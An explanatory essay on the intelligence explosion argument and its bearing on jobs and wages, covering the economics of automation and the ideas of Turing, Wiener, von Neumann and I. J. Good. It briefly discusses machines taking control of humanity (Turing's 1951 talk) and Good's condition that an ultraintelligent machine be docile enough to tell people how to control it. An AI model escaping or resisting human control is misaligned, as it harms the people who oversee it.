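# The intelligence explosion argument and its link to automation and unemployment

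## What the intelligence explosion argument says and how it bears on jobs

An intelligence explosion is a fast rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. The argument that one could occur starts from the premise that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design machines better than people do. It would design a machine better than itself, and that machine could repeat the step. If each step brings a large enough gain, machine ability soon rises far beyond human ability.

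The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He called the machine that sets off the process an "ultraintelligent machine", while later writers use the term "superintelligence". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links the other common terms causally, with "recursive self-improvement" as the mechanism, in which AI systems do the work that improves AI systems, "intelligence explosion" as the process that results, and "singularity" as the supposed end state.

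Since the 1940s, people who expected machines to improve themselves have also predicted what would happen to human labour. A worry has long been technological unemployment, in which people are out of work because machines do it rather than because of a recession. Economists have also debated automation, but mostly without considering an intelligence explosion.

Much of the explosion argument depends on the words "large enough". Discoveries tend to get harder once a field has made the easy ones, so a better designer may still make slower progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. AI progress keeps speeding up, with no extra researchers or computing power from outside, if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate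 of further improvement by more than 1%. If efficiency first doubles in 12 months, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months with an elasticity of 1.5, and about 17, 24 and 34 months with an elasticity of 0.5.

Taken literally, the shrinking series would reach infinity after about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for that mathematical case and call the weaker condition self-sustaining acceleration. Most other writers use "explosion" for any very fast rise with this cause.

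### Tasks, jobs, wages and the labour share

When people say that machines take jobs, they may mean that machines do tasks people used to be paid for, that people cannot find work, that wages fall, or that a smaller share of national income goes to workers. Any of these can happen without the others.

Strictly speaking, automation applies to tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to patients, manages staff and writes up findings. A machine that reads X-rays automates one of these tasks, and the hospital may still employ as many radiologists as before. Even workers who do lose their jobs may quickly find others or retire, without adding to the unemployment rate.

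Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson found that over roughly four decades of computerisation, American accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Their explanation is that software automated the simple parts of the accounting job, so fewer people qualified for what remained, while scanners and tracking systems automated the skilled parts of the inventory job, which opened it to almost anyone.

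The average wage can rise even when the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so if the share halves from 60% to 30% while output per worker triples, the average wage rises by half. In the United States, the share fell less sharply, from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that reduced workers' share also increased total income. Their estimate assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because big firms gained power over prices, they would expect the fall to have lowered wages directly.

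### A consultant and a machine

For example, a self-employed management consultant might work ten hours a day. Each project needs eight hours of analysis and two hours with the client, so the consultant finishes one a day, and the client pays $1,000 for it.

Now a machine can do the analysis equally well for $50 a project. It substitutes for the consultant's work as an analyst, lowering demand for that work. But it complements the consultant's work with clients, because each finished analysis needs two hours of a person's time with a client, and there are now many more finished analyses. The consultant spends all ten hours with clients and completes five projects a day. At the old price, the projects bring in $5,000, and the consultant keeps $4,750 after paying $250 for the machine.

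The old price is unlikely to last, because every other consultant can hire the same machine. If the price drops to $300, five projects still leave the consultant with $1,250, a quarter more than before. But a hundred consultants who used to sell a hundred projects a day can now deliver five hundred. If clients want only two hundred, forty consultants can do all the work, and the other sixty must leave the trade or undercut those who stay. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (March 2026), the economists Imas and Shukla argue that the outcome depends on demand and on how many tasks a job contains. As a rule, they say, employment in a trade grows if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%, and shrinks if sales rise by less.

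The two hours with the client are a bottleneck, which is an input that is hard to replace and so limits output no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. Even if a machine did the analysis instantly and for free, the consultant could still complete only five projects a day.

The consultant could also use the free hours to serve one client better. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. Imas and Shukla work through the consequences. Suppose a worker has ten hours for two equally demanding tasks, and each hour adds one point of quality. Without a machine, the worker spends five hours on each task, and the result is 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does one task at quality 5, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, and the result is 5 × 10 = 50. Even if the machine is half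 as good as the worker, at quality 2.5, the result is 2.5 × 10 = 25, the same as without it.

Now suppose the machine can also handle clients, for $30 a meeting. A firm will then pay a consultant no more than $30 to hold one, and five meetings fill the day, so the consultant can earn at most $150 a day. Going back to analysis would pay even less, because eight hours of it save the firm only $50. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the general rule. Once machines can do all work and there is enough computing power to run them, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace that worker in the task where replacement costs most. The consultant's pay rose when the machine took over eight hours of the job, then collapsed when it took over the last two. Restrepo finds the same drop when machines learn to do a worker's last remaining task after computing power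 is already plentiful.

The cap can be higher than the original pay. If a meeting had required $400 of computing, the cap would be $2,000 a day, twice that pay. The cap can also change. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that if a machine can produce a great deal with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the owners of power plants will be able to charge a great deal for it, which makes human labour less expensive by comparison. Trammell argues that almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it, but that theory alone does not determine which effect on wages is larger. Wages fall if, for example, people and robots have to share limited natural resources, or if investors shift their money from tools that help workers to machines that work alone.

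### Why economists expect displaced workers to find other work

Economists have a standard reply to fears of technological unemployment, and the first half of the consultant's story contains much of it. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that most jobs have survived automation because it also complements labour and raises output in ways that increase demand for workers. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes two opposing forces. Machines displace people from particular tasks, but they also cut costs, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things that somebody has to produce.

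On this view, anyone who believes otherwise commits the lump-of-labour fallacy, which is the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so people lose every hour of work that a machine takes over. History is strong evidence against this assumption. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

The reply is about total employment over the long run, so any particular worker can take little assurance from it. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. Autor and Thompson note that during the Industrial Revolution, five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

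It also assumes that when demand grows or a new occupation appears, people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than machines. That has been true of every machine so far, but it would no longer hold under full automation, in which machines can do every paid task as well as people and more cheaply. The amount of work would still not be fixed, but machines could do the additional work too, including work in occupations that nobody has thought of yet.

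One possible objection is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade even when one makes everything more cheaply. By the same logic, people would specialise in the work where machines have the smallest advantage. Restrepo answers that computing power keeps growing faster than the supply of human labour. If some essential work relied on people alone, it would limit growth in the rest of the economy, and automating it would become profitable too. People might keep doing work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps crafts or hospitality, but there too the cost of a machine replacement caps the wage. So people would still have useful work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it would pay enough to live on.

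Autor and Thompson defend the standard reply for the near future but accept that it has a limit. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and they think governments should prepare for the possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value.

### Four ways to connect the two claims

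The most familiar connection is that an intelligence explosion would cause mass unemployment. A machine that outdid people at research could presumably learn most other work, and full automation would follow. Several other conditions would have to hold: skill at research has to carry over to other work, the machines have to cost less than the people, physical jobs need robots, and employers and lawmakers have to allow the machines. Even then, the immediate consequence is the cap on pay. Unemployment follows if the cap is below the legal minimum wage or below what people will accept. Rapid change would probably make unemployment worse, since Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of moving workers between trades rise with the pace of change. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists AI self-improvement among the reasons the people most alarmed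 about jobs expect continued jumps in what AI can do.

Rising unemployment might instead be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. On this view, machines work their way up through human occupations, with AI research near the top, and the number of people out of work shows how far they have got. The consultant gives a reason to doubt this, since pay and employment can hold up, or even grow, until machines master the last task. Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, argues that AI able to cause an explosive rise in productivity could arrive soon after AI that causes lasting unemployment, or even before it. The sign would then come too late to be useful, or not at all.

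Automation can also cause the explosion. The explosion requires machines to take over only one occupation, AI research, which employs few people. Bottlenecks matter here just as they do in consulting. If machines did 80% of the researchers' work instantly and people still had to do the rest at the old speed, research would go at most five times faster. The human part of the work would keep researchers employed but also hold back the explosion. Some bottlenecks do not protect jobs, though. AI research needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of chips could slow the explosion long after machines had replaced every human researcher.

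The remaining connection is that machines that do paid work earn income to buy more computing power, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these make AI better still. The loop does not depend on anyone losing a job. In the example, the machine's owner collected $250 a day from a consultant who was earning more than ever. The spending can also come before the income, since AI companies still finance it largely with money from investors who expect large revenues later. If those investors came to doubt that machines would take over much paid work, they could stop funding AI companies before the explosion began.

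An intelligence explosion and mass displacement of workers could also happen separately. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves very fast at designing algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but not at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Most jobs might then survive an explosion, at least for a time. Mass displacement could also happen without machines that can design machines. Imas and Shukla worry more about truck drivers than about consultants, because driving is most of the job and a company that automates it saves the whole wage. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and self-driving trucks could put many of them out of work even if AI research never sped up. Restrepo models an economy in which machines can do all work, including science. In this model, labour's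 share of income falls towards zero, and output grows faster than the supply of computing power because scientific progress makes each unit of computing more productive. An explosion would still require the supply of computing power itself to explode.

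## Turing, Wiener and von Neumann, 1947–1958

The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann helped to found the theory of computers and automatic control. Between them they worked out much of what later writers combined into an argument about self-improving machines and jobs. Wiener wrote about jobs, von Neumann wrote about machines that build more complex machines, and of the three only Turing connected the two subjects.

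### Turing's masters and servants

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The text is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of his papers edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, people who did calculations for a living, so that large-scale calculation by hand would die out. He also expected it to create work for mathematicians, who would have to put problems into a form the machine could use. Most of these problems would be too big for anyone to have tried by hand.

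Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into masters and servants. The masters would write its "instruction tables", which we now call programs. The servants would feed in punched cards, repair faulty parts and collect data. In time, he said, the machine would take over both kinds of work. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, "girls" at the time read values from curves by eye and punched them on cards, but a device could read the curves directly. The masters were also "liable to get replaced", because once a technique became routine, somebody could write instruction tables that let the computer carry it out.

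Turing suggested that the masters might not allow this, and might instead "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone proposed it. He called this reaction "a very real danger".

The masters' work was programming, so Turing was describing a computer that takes over the programming of computers. Compilers are a later example. Early programmers translated formulas into machine instructions by hand. Once they had a standard method, they could write it as a program and have the machine do the translation, so each later program took less human labour. This took a task away from programmers and made the computer more useful, including for writing further programs. Replacing the women who read curves did not make the computer more useful in this way. People still had to invent each programming technique and make it routine before the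 machine could take it over, which limited the speed of the process Turing described.

Later in the lecture Turing imagined a machine that could improve its own software by modifying its instruction tables. After running for some time, it might still produce the kind of results its makers wanted, but much more efficiently, using instructions they would no longer recognise. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. He did not suggest that each improvement would make the next one easier, and he told his audience not to expect a machine to write a great many new programs unaided. He said that any one person adds only a little to what humanity knows, and that it would be unfair to expect more of a machine.

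### The intellectuals' jobs

Turing was bolder in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk he gave in about 1951 on a BBC radio discussion programme. He described a machine that would learn from a schoolmaster. It would record everything it heard, said and did, and use indexes to find similar past situations and how its choices had turned out. When the precedents conflicted, it would at first use a crude rule, such as choosing the option with the most precedents in its favour. By a late stage of its education, it would probably have investigated for itself which rule to use, and so improved its own way of learning.

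Turing then considered what would follow if people could build such machines. He expected great opposition from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job", but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying and to keep up with them. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

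By 1951 Turing had put a rapid rise in machine ability and a prediction about jobs into the same paragraph. He attributed the rise to the machines' long lives and their conversations with each other, and did not say that they would design better machines. His reassurance about jobs is also weaker than it sounds, because although trying to understand a superior machine would keep people busy, he did not say why anyone would pay them to do it.

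Bernardo Gonçalves, a scholar of Turing's work, reads these passages as serious satire rather than reassurance. In November 1946, after newspapers began to write about "electronic brains", the physicist Douglas Hartree and Charles Darwin, the director of Turing's laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to *The Times* to play down the idea that the new machines could replace thought. Gonçalves takes the masters and their gibberish as a reply to men like these, who were content for machines to take over routine labour but held that machines could not do their own work. On this reading, the danger Turing had in mind was that automation would replace the servants but not the masters. Gonçalves adds that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly through society.

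Copeland, by contrast, calls the machines' seizure of control "comic-strip stuff", though he credits Turing with a profound grasp of what computers could become. The 1947 lecture supports Gonçalves on the main point, because the joke about gibberish depends on Turing's plainly serious technical claim that a machine can take over any technique once it is routine. The hope about power is more speculative, since Turing mocked the masters in the lecture but did not say who would gain when they lost their position.

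### Wiener and the factory without employees

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visited England in the spring of 1947 and talked with Turing about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. That November he finished the introduction to his book *Cybernetics*, which proposed using a fast computer as the central nervous system of a factory. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply the computer with information, motors would carry out its instructions, and gauges would measure what the motors had done so that the computer could correct them. He thought that developing an assembly line without workers would take only as much engineering effort as radar had received during the war.

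Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. An American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second revolution would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Once it was complete, a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy. Wiener compared the machines to slaves, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. His argument is an early, informal version of the cap on pay that Restrepo later derived.

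Wiener thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution. His forecast therefore differs from the explosion argument, because people would still design the machines. He did say that Butler's idea that machines might come to dominate people was no longer just a metaphor, but he did not attribute the danger to machines that improve machines.

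Wiener's answer was a society "based on human values other than buying or selling", and he took the problem to the trade unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American federation of unions, listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. Wiener thought union officials knew a great deal about wage disputes and working conditions but were unprepared for questions about whether there would be work at all.

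In August 1949 Wiener tried again, writing to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, the UAW. He told Reuther that a leading industrial corporation had asked him for advice on automatic controls. He had refused because he expected the technology to lead to factories without employees and, with industry organised as it was, to disastrous unemployment. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or possibly in only two if a war took workers into the armed forces and factories had to replace them quickly.

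Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop others from having the same idea, so he offered Reuther two alternatives. The union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could try to have the idea suppressed. He promised to support either course without payment. The first option would not have saved any jobs, but it would have given workers a share of the income that went to the machines' owners.

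Wiener's public warnings grew starker in 1950. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he predicted unemployment so severe that "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke", as quoted in The American Interest. That August he told a newspaper that Moscow and the new mechanical brains might together bring America a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a story reposted by the blog Afflictor. At a dinner in New York, he told business managers that automatic factories might arrive faster than society could provide for the people they replaced, especially if there was a third world war, according to Time's *Science* pages.

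Wiener's approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted. The American Interest recounts that Reuther and other labour leaders were more hopeful than he was, partly because they expected machines to take over the dirtiest and dullest jobs and create better ones.

### Whether Wiener ignored economics

The depression Wiener predicted did not come. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a blog post written as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts American unemployment at about 6% when Wiener was writing and about 7% in later decades, against 20% in the Great Depression. The post quotes an estimate that more than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to a first wave of automation that began in the 1960s. But there was no lasting mass unemployment, and the post attributes Wiener's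 mistake to his neglect of how economies adjust.

It uses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that 30 units of labour make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same 30 units can make 15 hot dogs and 15 buns. Some workers move from making hot dogs to making buns, everyone still has work, and more food is produced.

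One reader replied that Wiener's second revolution, which devalues the brain, had not yet happened, so events could not have refuted him. If machines could do whatever an average person can do, for less than the minimum wage or the cost of staying alive, the usual adjustments would not help. In the example, the displaced workers find work only because nobody has built a cheaper machine for making buns. The reader also doubted that Wiener had given a date.

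Wiener's 1949 letter to Reuther does give a time limit, twenty years, which weakens this defence. The letter described controls that he thought engineers could already build. Part of his mistake was about technology, since the United States still had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s. But factories did eventually install computer controls, and most people went on finding work, which counts in favour of his critics. The defence works better for the claim in *Cybernetics*, which is about what happens once machines can do all the routine thinking that people are paid for, because no machine of Wiener's time came close to doing that.

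### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Von Neumann treated machines that make machines as a problem in logic. Living things reproduce, and over time some have evolved into more complex forms. Yet it might seem that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, because it has to hold the plans for its product as well as the tools to build it. If that were so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

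Von Neumann's solution was to separate the plans from the builder. The builder, which he called a universal constructor, can make any automaton, or self-operating machine, whose description it reads from a tape. He modeled it on Turing's universal machine, which can perform any computation whose instructions are on its tape. To reproduce, von Neumann's system first follows the description to build a new automaton, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the offspring. If the tape describes the whole system, including the parts that do the copying, the offspring can also reproduce.

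The constructor can be simpler than its product, because a longer tape can describe a more complex automaton. If a chance error changes the tape, the offspring will be different and will pass the change on to its own offspring. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a threshold of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata at least as complex as themselves. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted to find the minimum a machine needs in order to evolve, and copying alone was too easy a goal because crystals copy themselves without ever becoming more complex.

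Crossing this threshold would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. The constructor builds whatever the tape describes, but it does not work out how to improve the description. Improvements come from chance changes and selection, which may be very slow. I. J. Good, a friend of Turing's, later proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design the improvements itself instead of relying on chance.

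Von Neumann wanted his automata to perform useful tasks besides reproducing, and, according to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted those tasks to grow more complex as the machines evolved. But he treated the tasks as a matter of logical design, not as work that people were paid to do. The theory was also far from any real machine. It was unfinished when he died in 1957, and *Von Neumann universal constructor* (2020) dates the first full implementation, a computer simulation by Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento, to 1995.

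The word "singularity" entered this debate through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam, a mathematician who had known von Neumann for 25 years, recalls a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity does not settle towards any value, or even towards infinity. The phrase therefore suggests an unpredictable future more than unlimited growth.

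The sentence is weak evidence for crediting von Neumann with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of them used the phrase. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer about a first draft of the memoir, Ulam (1957) said he had written the draft in haste, though he still had time to make changes. The sentence describes the acceleration of technology in general and does not mention machines that design machines or the effect on jobs.

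## I. J. Good and the ultraintelligent machine, 1951–1970

The British statistician Irving John Good replaced von Neumann's chance errors with deliberate design by a machine that understands its own construction and can work out a better one. For much of the Second World War, Good was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men discussed intelligent machines there and played chess, which Good won.

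In 1951, Good reviewed a book by Douglas Hartree, who co-wrote the letter to *The Times* about electronic brains. The review appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Good cited it in 1962 to support his claim that intelligent machines would make science develop explosively, and again in 1965 for the intelligence explosion itself. By his own account, then, the idea dates from about the time of Turing's radio talk.

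### A lecture at IBM

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was training to recognise shapes. Good was unimpressed by the results so far. He listed the well-chosen name among Rosenblatt's main contributions and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. But he thought partly random networks joined to an ordinary computer were a likely route to an intelligent machine.

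Good defined learning as changing a procedure based on experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making these changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and a machine could learn to improve that too, then the method for improving it, and so on. Turing's schoolroom machine, which would investigate for itself which rule to follow, would learn in this way. So far, the lecture describes a single machine that gets better at learning.

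On the last page, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines, and it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

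The lecture contains nothing else on employment, and this claim is about whether people would need to work. If machines can make whatever people want, nobody has to work to produce it. But people who live on wages still have to work to buy it, unless somebody gives them a share of the output. Good did not say who would own the machines or how everyone else would get an income.

Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. Von Neumann had used the same phrase in lectures in 1949 for the threshold of complexity above which, he said, the process could become "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes those lectures.

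If Good was right about critical size, machines would take few jobs before the explosion, so people could not rely on rising unemployment as a warning. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The transition has been much longer than he feared, because computers became useful and began to replace clerks while they were far less capable than anything he would have called a brain.

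### From a lizard to unemployment

Four years later, Good connected the explosion directly to unemployment in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short essay in an anthology he edited, *The Scientist Speculates*. Computers could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have thought of. One proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. Because programmers could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks, Good expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years.

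He then used the history of evolution to estimate how hard the rest of the job would be. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years passed in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". The lizard is limited by its small brain. If engineers could match it, they could probably match a human baby by spending many times as much, and the baby Newton or better by spending a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

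At this stage, Good predicted, science would develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and scientists "might have to take a back seat". The main machines would also design low-grade robots, which would take orders from people but have their "brains" in the main machines. These robots would be so efficient that they would cause unemployment, just as the elimination of disease would cause overpopulation. Good expected the machines to offer political and economic suggestions, which he thought would be needed to compensate for the problems they had created.

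Wiener expected routine workers to lose their jobs first and thought skilled scientists might keep theirs. In Good's essay, machines overtake scientists first, and manual workers lose their jobs later to robots developed through the machines' research. Because the robots' thinking happens elsewhere, even a low-grade robot could draw on the best mind available, so workers who retrained would probably face robots in their next job too.

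Good offered no remedy of his own. He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. This would also have kept the machine out of private hands. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He gave the cost as a power of ten, which Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, reads as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good's estimate was so high because the human cortex has about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He added that he might have overestimated the cost, since electronic components would soon run about a million times as fast as a neuron.

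The argument from evolution is the weakest part of the essay. The time evolution spent on a stage is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it, because evolution had no goal and could not reuse a useful trait in an unrelated animal. Good's own examples also count against the order he proposed, since programs already played draughts in 1962 but nobody had built anything like a lizard.

### Doubts about a ceiling

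Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case people would have to be content with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a huge memory and only a little intelligence. Such machines would transform research and trade. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though gifted people would find most of it uninspired. The main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would then be to breed human geniuses, who might find a way through the ceiling.

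In a note, Good suggested that intelligence might have a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. That would explain why genius is supposed to be close to madness and why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred to explain the first by the bad treatment that geniuses and madmen often receive when they are young, and the second by the size of the human head, which may already be as big as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. A limit on head size would not apply to a machine, and he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

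An editor's note at the end of the essay raises the separate problem that some scientific questions might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Its example, psychical research, is dated, but the point holds for any field where progress is slow for reasons other than a shortage of clever people.

### Paying the unemployed more

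"What to do about Automation", the next piece in the book, discusses the same unemployment but not the intelligence explosion. Oliver Selfridge, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, called automation one of the century's pressing problems, especially because of unemployment. He proposed treating unemployment as "a harder job than most" and paying people for it accordingly. If the payments were generous enough, he wrote, people would gladly give up half the money to have a job.

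Under Selfridge's proposal, which may have been half joking, the unemployed might receive $200 a week while a typical job paid $100. Nobody would work for the money. People would work because they liked the job, the company, or having something to do, and would in effect pay $100 a week for it. The proposal separates income from occupation, which a job normally provides together. Good had promised in his lecture that people would not need to work, but that alone provides neither. If machines did most of the work, the money for Selfridge's scheme would have to come mainly from what they produced. Wiener's first suggestion to Reuther was a small version of this arrangement.

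### The ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. Good included it because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. The passage people remember takes up a few lines near the start.

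Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the subject, Chalmers traces the basic argument to this passage.

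Barrat points out that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out the condition that the machine be docile. The condition is strange because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it is already well disposed towards them. Good never quite gave up this way of thinking. In 1982, as lukeprog records, he wrote that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of building an ethical one.

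Good's famous sentence makes only inventors' work unnecessary, but his definition covers much more. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity is also a better accountant, lawyer and teacher than any human being, so it can do all mental work before the explosion starts. The explosion itself requires less, since a machine that was better than people only at designing machines could set it off. Good's definition therefore included the ability to replace office workers, but whether the machine would be cheap enough to do so remained open.

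### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

In August 1962, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine capable of only ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If people could build such a machine at all, Good thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

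Good's concession to Bowden matters a good deal for jobs. At his 1962 estimate of $500 million for a machine and an assumed interest rate of 5%, the interest alone would be $25 million a year, enough to pay 5,000 clerks $5,000 each. No employer would buy such a machine to do the work of one clerk, or even a hundred. It would be worth buying only for work where being cleverer than everyone else is extremely valuable, most obviously science. Ordinary workers would be safe until the machines had designed much cheaper ones, which is the order of events in the 1962 essay. This reasoning assumes that every machine must be bought at full price. If the intelligence were in a program that anyone could copy onto cheap hardware, Bowden's objection would fail and the clerks would lose this protection.

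Good did not derive the figure of double the cost, and another remark in the paper makes it look doubtful. He mentions an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, and adds that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If they are not, adding neurons is not enough, and somebody also has to find out how to connect them.

Good tried to estimate the machine's value to decide what price would be reasonable. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good used this sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anybody would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even this might be hard to raise without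 building the machine first.

On these figures, the investment is worth making if the chance of success is better than one in a billion. But Good also wrote that the sign of the value was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant. If a large loss is possible, a large potential gain is not enough to justify the investment. If a disaster would be as bad as a success would be good, and the two are equally likely, the project's expected value is zero before subtracting its cost, even if success is worth a megakeynes.

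Until the ultraintelligent machine was built, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He thought that by about 1980 the achievements of these partnerships would probably encourage large grants for further development, which would help pay for a machine that made the human partners unnecessary.

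### Testing the argument

Good's few lines leave out several steps. A fuller version of the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
3. A better designer than the people who made the machine can design a better machine than they did, and so a better machine than itself.
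4. Somebody builds the new machine, which can then do the same in its turn.
5. The improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

By definition the machine outdoes any one person, but a team would have built it. If a thousand engineers needed ten years to design the first machine, that would be 10,000 years of work. A machine that did the work of ten of the best engineers would need a thousand years to put in the same effort. It could start from their results, and Good wanted people to teach it its own construction, but the next step might still take as much new work as the last one.

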